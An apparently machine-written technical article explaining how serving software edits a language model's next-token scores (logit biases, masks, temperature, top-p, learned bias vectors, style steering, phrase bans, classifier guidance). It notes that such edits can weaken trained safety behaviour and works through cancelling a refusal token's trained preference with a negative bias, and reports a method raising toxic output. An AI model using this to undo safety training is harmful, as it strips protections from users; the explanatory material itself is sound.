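# Editing a language model's next-token scores at decoding time: what it changes, and what it does to trained safety behaviour

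## How a model's scores become text, and where they can be changed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every piece of text that could come next. Separate software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one piece. Whoever runs that software can change what the model writes by altering the scores before the pick, without retraining the network or rewording the user's request. Programmers do this to ban words, keep output in a fixed format and watermark machine-written text. AI safety researchers study the method because it can also weaken or strengthen trained behaviour, such as declining to help with a crime.

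A token is a word, part of a word or symbol that the model reads and writes as one unit. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a guide from the company behind the text game AI Dungeon, gives the example of " Paris", which is one token with its leading space, while the rarer " paris" is two, " par" and "is". A token's raw score is its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. Logits depend on the prefix, which is the prompt plus all the tokens the model has written so far.

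### From scores to a chosen token

Logits do not add up to one, so the software cannot use them directly as probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

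Decoding means repeatedly choosing a token from these probabilities. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives a simplified example with the prefix "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks "all", adds it to the prefix and runs the model again, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the software picks a special end-of-text token. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Because each chosen token joins the prefix, an edit that changes one token also changes the logits at every later step.

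The simplest rule for choosing a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. It gives the same text every time for the same prefix, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Random sampling instead draws each token in proportion to its probability, but the thousands of unlikely tokens in the tail of the distribution together hold enough probability that the software draws one fairly often, and the sentence goes wrong.

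Most services therefore use one or more settings to reshape the distribution before sampling. Temperature divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits. In the example above, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that a temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so many services treat it as a request for greedy decoding.

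Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and discards the rest. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the size of the group varies from step to step. In Raschka's example, five tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Top-k with k = 3 drops the last two and rescales the others to 0.556, 0.278 and 0.167. Top-p with p = 0.80 keeps the same three, because the first two add up to only 0.75. If the software first applies a temperature of 0.5, the first two probabilities become 0.734 and 0.183, which add up to more than 0.80, so top-p keeps only those two tokens.

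### What adding a number to a logit does

Suppose someone adds a number b to one token's logit and leaves the others alone. The effect is easiest to see in odds, the probability that the token comes next divided by the probability that it does not. A token's odds equal its own exponential divided by the sum of all the other exponentials. Adding b multiplies the top of that fraction by eᵇ and leaves the bottom unchanged, so it multiplies the odds by exactly eᵇ. The new probability is

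p′ = p·eᵇ / (1 − p + p·eᵇ)

In the three-token example, subtracting 2 from the first logit gives logits of 0, 1 and 0, and probabilities of 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. The first token's odds drop from 1.99 to 0.27, a factor of e⁻², or 0.135. The second token is still 2.718 times as likely as the third, because the edit moves probability from the first token to the other two in proportion to their original probabilities.

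The multiplication is always the same, but its effect on the probability is not. A bias of +5 multiplies the odds by about 148:

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after +5 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 148 | 0.993 |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |

A bias of +5 turns an even chance into a near certainty and can make a rare token more likely than not, but a one-in-a-million token still appears only about once in 6,700 draws. Negative biases are limited in the same way. A bias of −5 lowers a probability of 0.999 only to 0.87. The effect of a bias therefore depends on both its size and the probability the model already gives the token at that prefix.

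In a real GPT-3 example published by Latitude, the prompt asked for the capital of France, and the model gave " Paris" a probability of 41%. A bias of −1 lowered that to about 20%, close to the 20.6% that the formula predicts. The request used a temperature of zero, so the model still chose " Paris" over the runner-up, which stood at 18%. A bias of −10 removed " Paris". Under greedy decoding, an edit has no visible effect until it changes which token ranks first, and from then on it changes the choice every time. Under random sampling, the effect grows gradually with the bias.

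The sampling settings also change how strong a bias is. If the software adds a bias b before dividing by the temperature T, the effective bias is b/T. A bias of +5 then multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at a temperature of 0.5, but by only about 12 at a temperature of 2. Top-k and top-p can cancel a bias. A token whose probability has been raised from 0.000001 to 0.00015 will usually still fall outside the group that top-p keeps, so its probability is set to zero.

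### Where the edit happens in serving software

A logit edit is any change to the logits or next-token probabilities after the model has computed them and before the software picks a token. The simplest is a logit bias, a fixed number that the software adds to one token's logit at every step. OpenAI accepts biases from −100 to 100 on the models that support them. Researchers have also trained a bias for every token in the vocabulary. A mask sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, usually by replacing their logits with minus infinity. A fixed list or the rules of a grammar can determine which tokens are forbidden. Temperature, top-k and top-p are also logit edits by this definition, though they don't change which token scores highest.

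The code that makes such an edit is called a logits processor. In Transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library for running models, a processor receives the tokens so far and the current scores, and returns new scores. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* lists processors for temperature, top-k, top-p, additive biases, banned words and watermarks, all with these same inputs and output. It also lists one that enforces a minimum length by masking the end-of-text token until the text is long enough. Given the prompt "A number:", a small model wrote "one" and stopped. With a minimum length of ten tokens, it wrote "one thousand, nine hundred and ninety-four". The processor only kept the model from stopping, and the rest of the number came from the model's own scores.

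vLLM is an open-source server that runs a model for many requests at once. At each step, vLLM works through the edits in a fixed order:

1. It masks every token outside an allowed list, if the request has one, and then masks banned words.
2. It enforces any minimum length and adds the logit biases.
3. It applies penalties to tokens that have already appeared.
4. It divides by the temperature.
5. It applies min-p, which drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the leader's, and then top-k and top-p.
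6. It draws a token.

For a greedy request, the server takes the leading token after the third step. The server applies the bias before the temperature, so the b/T rule holds here. Top-k and top-p also work on the edited scores, so a large enough bias can move a token into or out of the set they keep. vLLM's *Logits Processors* distinguishes edits that can change the leading token, such as a bias, from edits that cannot, such as min-p. The server skips the latter when every request in a batch is greedy.

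Operators can also write their own processors. According to vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, the server loads them only when it starts, but an individual request can switch a loaded processor on and pass it settings. The example there masks every token except one that the request names. A processor can read the tokens generated so far, so its edits can vary with the text at each step. This interface is recent, and the rebuilt core that the vLLM team announced in March 2026 did not yet support logits processors, according to vLLM's *Model Runner V2*.

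The rebuilt core also draws tokens without computing the softmax in full. It uses the Gumbel-max method, which adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the token with the largest total. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. A logit bias adds a fixed amount to a token's total, which can change the selection when the totals are close but makes little difference to a token whose logit is far below the highest.

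Many servers report log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities, but these do not always reflect an edit. By default, vLLM computes them from the raw logits, before any edit, so a user sees the unedited model's log-probabilities next to text generated from edited logits. An operator can configure the server to report the edited values instead. Transformers can return both versions, and the GPT-3 figures that Latitude printed already included the bias.

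### Other ways to change the same answer

Editing logits is one of several easily confused ways to change what a model writes. OpenAI's instructions for logit bias use the prompt "To reheat the soup, use a", with a bias of +5 on " microwave". Suppose a model usually recommends a pot on the stove, but the person running it wants answers about microwaves.

| Method | What the person changes | With the soup |
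|---|---|---|
| Logit edit | The scores, after the model has computed them | Add 5 to the logit of " microwave" |
| Prompting | The text that the model reads | Add "I only have a microwave" to the request |
| Prefilling | The opening of the answer | Write "Put the soup in the microwave" and let the model continue |
| Activation editing | The numbers that pass between the network's layers | Add a pattern associated with microwaves to one layer's output |
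| Fine-tuning | The network's weights, the numbers that it learned in training | Train the model further on answers that recommend a microwave |
| Best-of-n sampling | Which finished answer the user receives | Sample eight answers and keep one that mentions a microwave |

A prompt changes the context and the computation that follows from it, but not the weights, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. The model can then adjust the whole answer to the new fact, for example by suggesting a suitable bowl and a shorter heating time. A bias instead raises one token's score at every step, whether or not the token fits. If the model repeats "microwave" too often, OpenAI advises trying a smaller bias.

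Prefilling is the technique most similar to a logit edit. A mask that allows only one token at each of the first few steps produces the same opening as a prefill, and the model then computes the same logits from there. An ordinary bias leaves other openings possible, but it continues to change the logits throughout the rest of the answer.

Activation editing takes place earlier in the computation. Adding one pattern to the activations can shift the logits of many related tokens at once, by amounts that depend on the prefix, but this requires access to the inside of the network, whereas a logit edit requires only the output. Fine-tuning is the most lasting of the six because the new weights apply to every later request with no extra code, while an operator can turn off a logit edit between requests.

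Best-of-n sampling generates n complete texts and selects one, without changing any logits. If one answer in five mentions a microwave, a batch of eight will contain at least one that does 83% of the time. If only one in a million does, a batch of eight will almost never contain one. Its advantage is that the selector can read the finished answers, while a logits processor has to act before the text is complete.

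### What training puts into the scores

How much these methods have to overcome depends on how the developer trained the model. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in enormous collections of text. Its logits reflect what usually comes next in such text. If the prefix is a question, the most likely continuation may be an answer, but it may also be another question, as in a list of exercises.

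In the second stage, the developer trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. In the third, the developer trains it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked one as better. In the textbook's example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The accepted response calls embezzlement a felony and declines to help, while the rejected one begins with fake expense reports. Training makes responses like the accepted one more probable and those like the rejected one less probable. Safety training is the part of these two stages that makes a model refuse harmful requests or handle them with care.

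A trained preference is a tendency to favour some responses over others, which the base model acquires in later training. It shows up as a difference between the logits that the base and trained models compute for the same prefix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model begins its reply to a harmful question with a certain refusing token 5% of the time, and the trained model does so 95% of the time. The token's odds have risen from 1/19 to 19, a factor of 361, which is the same as adding 5.9 (the natural logarithm of 361) to its logit. A bias of −5.9 would bring the token back to its old probability at that position. The preference would remain in the model, however, and the new logits it computes at the next step may favour refusing too.

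KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If p is the original distribution and q the edited one, then

KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The result is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as q gives more weight to tokens that were improbable under p. Subtracting 2 from the first logit in the three-token example produces a divergence of 0.43. The bias of +5 produces 0.65 when the token's initial probability is 0.5, 2.09 when it is 0.01, and 0.0006 when it is one in a million. For a whole text, the divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each step, so small divergences can add up over a long answer. Developers often use the same measure during preference training, as a penalty that keeps the new model close to the one it started from. KL divergence measures only how much the distribution changes,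 so an edit that makes a model more careful can have the same divergence as one that makes it less careful.

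## Fixed biases on single tokens: what they can and cannot shift

A logit bias can only change the scores of tokens, but people who set one usually want to change a word, a style or a habit.

### Tokens are not words

OpenAI's instructions give the example of discouraging the word "time" after the prompt "Once upon a". The developer has to look up two tokens, "time" and " time" with its leading space, and give both a bias of −100. The word can still appear with a capital letter, or as smaller tokens that together spell it. Token numbers also differ between models, so a developer who changes models has to look them up again.

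When a word splits into several tokens, a bias on one of them affects every other word that contains that token. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first token to remove "catatonic" also removes "cat" and every other word whose first token is "cat".

A model can still express a word's meaning when the word is completely banned. According to OpenAI, a model given the prompt "To make soup, you'll need a" and a bias of −100 on both forms of "pot" might answer "saucepan". The probability of "pot" goes to the other tokens, and the most likely of these are often synonyms. To remove the advice itself, the developer would have to ban the words for every suitable vessel, in every spelling, which would also block those words in harmless answers.

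### The ideal correction

A developer can choose biases by trial and error. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, instead worked out the best possible edit and how much of it a fixed vector can reproduce. This vector lists one bias for every token in the vocabulary, which means 128,256 numbers for Meta's Llama 3.1 model.

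The derivation starts from a reward r, a number that scores a finished text. It might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The aim is a new distribution over whole texts that earns a high reward but stays close to the original model. That means maximizing

average reward − τ × KL(new‖original)

where τ (tau) sets the price of moving away from the original. The solution multiplies each text's original probability by exp(r/τ) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With τ = 1, each correct text gains a factor of 2.718 over each wrong one.

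The software picks tokens, however, and not whole texts. To reach the same distribution one token at a time, it would have to know how each token affects the reward that comes at the end. The soft value Z holds that information. Suppose the original model finishes the text many times after a given prefix and token. The soft value is the average of exp(r/τ) over those endings. The best next-token distribution multiplies each token's original probability by its soft value and rescales. Since multiplying a probability amounts to adding to a logit,

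ideal logit = original logit + ln Z(prefix, token)

Suppose a model is partway through a problem and could write " plus" or " minus" next. It reaches the right answer 60% of the time after " plus" and 20% after " minus". With τ = 1, the soft values are 0.6 × 2.718 + 0.4 = 2.03 and 0.2 × 2.718 + 0.8 = 1.34. Their logarithms are 0.71 and 0.30, so the ideal edit raises " plus" by 0.41 relative to " minus". In another problem, where subtraction is the right step, the percentages are reversed and the ideal edit lowers " plus" by 0.41. A fixed vector has to make the same edit in both problems, so if the two kinds are equally common, the best compromise is to leave both scores unchanged.

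### When one vector is enough

A fixed vector matches the ideal correction exactly if the logarithm of the soft value splits into two parts:

ln Z(prefix, token) = δ(token) + c(prefix)

The first part, δ (delta), depends only on the token. The second, c, can vary between prefixes but is the same for every token at a given prefix. Only differences between logits affect the token probabilities, so the software can ignore c and add δ at every step. The condition therefore requires the added advantage of one token over another to be the same at every prefix.

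A fixed bias applies equally at every position, but few tokens are equally desirable at every position. The end-of-text token, for example, is useful after the answer but cuts it short if it comes earlier. The original logits partly reduce this problem. A model gives the end-of-text token very little probability in the middle of a sentence, so a moderate bias changes almost nothing there and has most of its effect at natural stopping points.

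To estimate the vector, Cohen and colleagues collect texts from the unedited model, score each one, and record the probability of each token that the model chose. For a token y, the estimate of its average soft value is

Ẑ(y) = (1/NP) Σ exp(r/τ) / π₀(y | prefix)

N is the number of texts and P is the number of positions sampled from each. The sum runs over the sampled positions where y occurred, and π₀ is the probability that the model gave y there. Dividing by π₀ makes up for how rarely the model chooses unlikely tokens, so a token chosen with probability 0.01 counts a hundred times as much as one chosen with certainty. The result estimates the average soft value y would have if inserted at random positions in the model's texts.

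The bias is then

δ(y) = ln(α + Ẑ(y)) − the average of the same quantity over all tokens

The small constant α avoids taking the logarithm of zero for tokens that never occurred, and it makes estimates based on little evidence less extreme. The method needs only texts, rewards and token probabilities, so it works without access to the model's weights.

It has two weaknesses. A token that the model chose once at a probability of one in a million enters the sum with a weight of a million, so the estimates for rare tokens are very noisy. The average also counts all positions equally, including those where the token would make no sense, while a bias matters mostly where the token is already plausible. Equal weighting does no harm if the split above holds exactly, but it can mislead when the token's value varies between positions.

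### How much improvement the theory guarantees

Since the split is never exact in practice, Cohen and colleagues also calculated what the mismatch can cost. At each prefix, take the gap between the ideal correction and the fixed vector for every token, after removing the best constant c. Square the gaps, add them up and take the square root. The largest result at any prefix that the ideal model could reach is ε (epsilon). The gain in average reward is then at least

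(V₀/R)(1 − e^(−R/τ)) − R·ε·√(T/8)

R is the highest possible reward when the lowest is zero. V₀ is the variance of the reward among the original model's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. T is the number of tokens in the text, and τ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model, as before.

The ideal edit would gain at least the first term. As the distribution moves gradually from the original to the ideal one, the average reward rises at a rate equal to the reward's current variance. If all of a model's answers to a question get the same reward, the edit has no better answers to favour, so V₀ and the guaranteed gain are both zero.

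The second term is an upper bound on the loss from using a single fixed vector. A mismatch of ε changes the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of at most ε²/4, which adds up to at most Tε²/4 over T tokens. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in any outcome's probability to ε√(T/8), so the average reward can differ by at most R times that amount.

With R = 1, τ = 1, T = 500 and V₀ = 0.25, the first term is 0.25 × (1 − 0.368) = 0.158. This V₀ is the highest variance a right-or-wrong reward allows, and it means the model gets every question right exactly half the time. The square root of 500/8 is 7.91, so the guarantee is positive only if ε is below 0.158/7.91, or about 0.02.

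That is a very tight limit. In the example of " plus" and " minus", the mismatch from those two tokens alone is 0.29, more than fourteen times the limit. If the error were spread evenly over all 128,256 tokens in Llama's vocabulary, each bias could be off by only about 0.00006. For a text four times as long, the limit on ε would be half as large. A real task is unlikely to meet these conditions, so the theorem explains what makes a fixed bias work but gives little assurance about any particular one. A bias that misses the limit may still do no harm, because the calculation allows for the worst case, in which all the errors lower the reward. Only an experiment can show what effect they have.

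### What a learned vector changed

Cohen and colleagues ran that experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They sampled 64 attempts at each training problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and used 128 positions from each attempt. They chose the reward so that exp(r/τ) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes the soft value the chance of finishing with the right answer. This requires a reward of minus infinity for wrong answers, but the theorem assumes a limited range of rewards, so it does not cover the vectors they tested for accuracy.

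They also tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They used greedy decoding for all the answers.

| Test | Questions | Without bias | With learned bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 30.30% | 33.14% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 33.89% | about 34.8% |
| GPQA | 45 | 22.20% | 28.90% |

Only the MATH result is clear. Its 95% confidence intervals extend about 1.3 points either way and do not overlap. The gain on GSM8K is smaller than its uncertainty of 2.5 points. On GPQA, the model went from 10 correct answers to 13, with an uncertainty of 13 points. Fine-tuning about ten million numbers inside the network raised GPQA to 14 correct answers, and Cohen and colleagues found fine-tuning stronger overall. They also tried a vector with only 32 different values, each shared by a cluster of similar-looking tokens. Its results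 stayed close to those of the unedited model, which suggests that the useful biases are specific to individual tokens.

To see what the bias vector had learned, they measured how much it changed each token's log-probability at the positions where the edited model wrote that token. It made only 137 of the 5,739 tokens that appeared more likely, and more than half of those barely changed. The largest increase multiplied a token's probability by about 17, and the largest decrease divided one by about 29.

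The end-of-text token and " Problem" rose most as a group. The test software ended the answer when either one appeared. Other tokens that rose included " Answer", " Since", " Compute" and the digits 1, 2 and 3. The tokens that fell most included " Question", " Examples", " Explanation" and " Lesson", which tend to begin a new exercise or a tutorial. Connecting words such as " Moreover" and " Clearly" also fell, as did people's names and leftover fragments of web pages.

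Hardly any of this suppression came from negative biases, since the lowest value in the vector was −0.00025. Raising the scores of a few tokens lowers the probability of all the others, and the loss is greatest in contexts where a raised token was already likely. " Question" probably fell so far because it tends to occur where " Problem" could also have started a new exercise.

The vector therefore favoured answers that set out their steps, state a result and stop, but it could not guide the choice of calculation. The checking program counted an answer as wrong if it could not find a final result in the text, so some of the improvement may come from cleaner endings rather than better mathematics. Several tokens were plainly promoted by accident, including "Personal", "Keywords" and the numbers 453 and 228. Cohen and colleagues attribute such cases to quirks of the data and limited evidence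 about rare tokens. They add that many of these biases have no effect, because the model would almost never write those tokens in a mathematical answer.

In a second experiment, they rewarded short answers and kept only settings that preserved accuracy on a validation set. The average answer on MATH shrank from 941 tokens to 864 for the Llama model and from 316 to 299 for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, which already ran close to the 1,024-token limit, barely changed in length. Fine-tuning cut the Llama answers to 466 tokens.

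In the Llama model, the vector promoted a single line break over a double one and " Use" over "Using", which tends to open a longer derivation. It also suppressed " Check", the start of a verification step that can catch mistakes. A fixed bias applies the same pressure to useful checking and to padding. Under stronger pressure for brevity, the model began to stop too early and its accuracy fell.

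### How much of the effect is in the first word

Other evidence suggests that a fixed edit can improve mathematical answers mainly by changing how they begin. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector that they added to the output of a network's last layer. Only the conversion into logits follows that layer, so the vector acts much like a fixed bias on each token's logit.

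Adding the vector to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, closed more than half the gap between the original model and a fully trained one, averaged over six mathematics tests. Most of the change in probability was on the token "To" as the first word of the answer. Starting the answer with "To", without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. A large gain on a reasoning test can therefore come from an opening word that leads the model into a kind of solution it could already write.

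The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model in the accuracy tests above. The preferred opening there was "Step", and starting the answer with it worked better than the vector under greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because the vector cannot be limited to one position, so it also disturbs later steps.

### Styles that depend on word choice

Style is a more promising target, because some styles differ in how often ordinary words occur. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a method called SWAI, which takes its biases from word counts and needs no training.

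SWAI starts with texts that people have labelled, for example as polite, neutral or impolite. For each token, it calculates the logarithm of the ratio between the odds of finding the token in the target class and the odds of finding it in the other classes. It then divides this by its standard error, so that a difference based on only a few occurrences counts for less.

Suppose "please" makes up 1% of the tokens in polite requests and 0.25% in the others. Without the method's smoothing, the log ratio is 1.39. If these rates come from 100 and 25 occurrences, the standard error is √(1/100 + 1/25) = 0.22, and dividing the log ratio by it gives a score of 6.2. If they come from 4 occurrences and 1, the standard error is 1.12 and the score is only 1.2.

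At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most probable next tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 that rank highest in a fixed table of style scores. This multiplies the odds of choosing one of those 50 by about 4.5, so if their combined probability was 50%, it becomes 82%. A token outside the top 100 gets no bias, however typical it is of the style. SWAI is slightly more flexible than a true fixed bias because whether a token receives the bias depends on which other tokens are probable at that step.

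The researchers tested base models from the Llama family and compared SWAI with a prompt that asked for the style. The table gives the share of texts that a judge assigned to the intended class.

| Task | Model | Prompt only | SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level (elementary, intermediate, advanced) | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1% | 84.5% |
| Reading level | Llama 3.2 1B | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Politeness (polite, neutral, impolite) | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 77.2% |
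| Politeness | Llama 3.2 1B | 49.5% | 79.2% |

The differences are large, but the prompt is a weak baseline because base models are not trained to follow instructions. The tests do not show that SWAI would beat a prompt on the instruction-trained models that most people use.

The size of the bias had a large effect on accuracy. For reading level with the larger model, accuracy was 64.7% with a bias of 1.0, peaked at 1.5, and fell at 2.0 and 2.5, where the text became less coherent. The choice of tokens mattered even more. When An and colleagues randomly shuffled the scores among the tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they aimed for elementary text but used the table for advanced text, accuracy for elementary text fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. The method can push text in the opposite direction just as readily, and they acknowledge that it can make text more harmful.

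In the toxicity test, some of the continuations were supposed to be toxic. When the prompt asked for toxic text, the judge found only 0.5% of those continuations toxic. SWAI raised this to 38%. Its overall accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 50.3% for prompting. DExperts, an older method that computes its corrections with additional trained models, produced toxic text in 58% of the cases where that was the target, but it had more false positives.

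### What the judges measured

The judge was GPT-4o, a language model given written criteria, and these figures depend on what it counted as success. For politeness, the criteria listed thanks, greetings, apologies, "please" and phrasing with "could" or "would" as signs of a polite request. The highest-scoring polite tokens in SWAI's table included "Thanks", " please", " Would" and " Could". The test therefore shows that the method can add conventional markers of politeness to a text. It is weaker evidence of whether a person would feel respected by the request as a whole.

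The reading-level criteria also overlap with SWAI's table. Short sentences and simple connecting words such as "because" and "but" counted as signs of elementary text. In the table, the full stop was the second most typical token of elementary writing, and the comma was among the most typical of advanced writing. A bias on punctuation alone can shorten or lengthen sentences.

Judges other than GPT-4o also detected the change in reading level. Gemini 3.5 Flash had almost the same overall accuracy. Three human annotators using the same definitions recognized the intended level in 78% of elementary texts, 63% of intermediate ones and 73% of advanced ones, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

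None of these judges assessed whether the content was true. One elementary sample that An and colleagues printed, about saving the Amazon rainforest, ends with "There are other rainforests in other parts of Africa," which wrongly implies that the Amazon is in Africa. The sample was still good enough for this test because it reads like a simple text for learners.

### Banning phrases

Many unwanted expressions are longer than one word. Paech and colleagues studied words and phrases that language models overuse in fiction, such as "voice barely above a whisper". In 2,000 stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. They collected lists of up to 8,000 words and phrases that the model overused and compared ways of removing them.

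The first method banned each phrase by putting a bias of −100 on its first token. The bias applies before the rest of the phrase is generated, so it also blocks every other use of that token. A few such bans do limited damage, but thousands remove much of the model's ordinary vocabulary. Paech and colleagues judged the method unusable at 2,000 phrases. At 8,000, writing quality, as scored by another language model, fell from 67.8 to 28 out of 100. The stories became repetitive and incoherent, with spelling and grammar errors.

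Their alternative checks the text against the list of banned phrases after each token. If it finds a match, it returns to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability at that position, and draws again. The word "voice" stays available everywhere except where it has just led to the banned phrase.

This is still a logit edit, but it applies at a single position. The software multiplies the probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1, and then rescales the probabilities. This is the same as subtracting 23 × s from the logit. At full strength, the method removed all 8,000 phrases, and quality stayed slightly above the unedited model's. It can also remove sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y", which have no fixed words to ban.

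A lower strength allows a listed phrase when the model has no likely alternative. In one example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list. The model gives the word a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 lowers the probability of "tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about twenty times that of "Mural", so the sampling settings discard "Mural" and the model writes "Tapestry". At a strength of 0.4, the method removed about 90% of the listed phrases in normal writing but still allowed them when a user explicitly asked for them, whereas a token ban of −100 blocks them even then.

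This method slows generation because the software throws away text each time it goes back, which can happen hundreds of times in one story. Output per second fell by 69% with 1,000 phrases on the list and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues describe these as worst cases, since few users need such long lists. They also fine-tuned on the corrected choices, which removed 83% to 92% of the phrases with almost no loss of writing quality. Fine-tuning avoids the delay but requires access to the weights.

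Backtracking solves the problem of shared tokens, but synonyms can still appear because the software recognizes only listed patterns. Paech and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of such bans in which forbidden words came back with small spelling changes or as closely related forms.

### Which behaviours are token-like enough

A fixed bias suits a behaviour that depends on the same few tokens in most contexts, provided that biasing those tokens does little damage elsewhere. Stopping sooner, using fewer paragraph breaks and avoiding one overused name nearly meet these conditions. Reading level and conventional politeness partly meet them, because thousands of small choices between common words add up to a visible difference in style. In all these cases, the model still determines the content, and the bias shifts probability between continuations that were already likely.

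A fixed bias cannot make a model reason correctly. The right digit, theorem or fact changes from problem to problem, so a bias that helps on one problem hurts on another. Estimating the bias vector more accurately would not remove this limit, because no single value for a token is right for both problems.

Behaviours such as refusing a request or giving a certain kind of advice fall in between. Particular words are typical of them, but a model can express them in many other ways, and whether they are appropriate depends on the context. A fixed bias can make these behaviours more or less frequent but cannot control them reliably. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) measured the difference for one unwanted behaviour in a small model. The behaviour's average score was 51% with repeated ordinary sampling, 65% with a fixed bias towards related words, and 99.5% with a correction recomputed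 at every step.

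## Corrections computed at each step by a second model or a reward

A bias that helps at one prefix can hurt at another, so a reliable correction has to change as the text grows. The usual way to achieve this is to run a second neural network alongside the first. At each step, it reads the prefix and supplies a number c for each candidate token, and the software adds these numbers to the logits:

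new logit = original logit + w × c(prefix, token)

The weight w sets the strength of the guidance. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives a rule of this form for reward-guided methods and notes that the methods differ mainly in how they define or approximate the scoring signal.

The ideal correction is the logarithm of the soft value, which depends on every way the text could end after a given token. There are too many endings to sum over, so researchers estimate the soft value or replace it with something easier to compute. Most of the methods date from 2020 to 2024 and were tested on models that are now several generations old. Later work has mostly kept the formulas and changed the source of the correction.

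### Classifiers that predict the finished text

Suppose the aim is formal writing. Bayes' rule gives the next-token probabilities of a model that writes only formal texts:

P(token | prefix, formal) ∝ P(token | prefix) × P(formal | prefix, token)

The sign ∝ means the software rescales the products to add up to one. The first factor comes from the original model. The second is the chance that the finished text will be formal if this token comes next, and its logarithm is the correction c. If the original model gives " want" a probability of 0.6 and " prefer" 0.2, but the chance of a formal text is 10% after " want" and 60% after " prefer", the products are 0.06 and 0.12, so the edit makes " prefer" twice as likely as " want". If the reward treats formal and informal texts as the mathematics experiment treated right and wrong answers, the chance of a formal text is exactly the soft value.

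*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trained a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text would have a desired attribute. For training, Yang and Klein cut each text at many points and gave every prefix the label of the whole text. Their hardest test was to complete the final couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line of a couplet, the system had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. Three classifiers, for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, each added a log-probability to the logits of GPT-2 Medium.

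A rule-based checker accepted 44% of the guided lines, compared with 21% from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none from the unedited model. It accepted only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines, because its rules are narrow. One line had to rhyme with "fear", and the software produced "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." Writing "clear" straight after "That's" would have put the rhyme two syllables too early. A classifier that scored only the text so far would have had no basis for favouring "pretty". The guidance also lowered the average score on an automatic grammar test from 0.52 to 0.44, the same as the fine-tuned model's score.

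A classifier of this kind has to read every candidate token separately, so Yang and Klein scored only the 200 most probable ones. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, had already found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. They trained a small language model on texts that each began with a code for their class, such as positive or negative. Given a code, this model computes how probable a text is within that class. If the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

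P(positive | text) = P(text | positive) / [P(text | positive) + P(text | negative)]

Running the small model twice, once with each code, gives this value for every possible next token. GeDi raises the value to a power ω greater than 1 and multiplies it by the token's original probability, which adds a correction of ω ln P(positive | text) to the token's score. Comparing the two runs also cancels whatever the classes share. For example, a model trained on film reviews tends to favour "cinematic" under both codes, so that word gains no advantage from the correction.

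GeDi used a model with 345 million weights to guide one with 1.5 billion, which raised the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. An earlier method, which repeatedly adjusted the large model's activations, took 3.1 seconds per token.

### Contrasting an expert with an anti-expert

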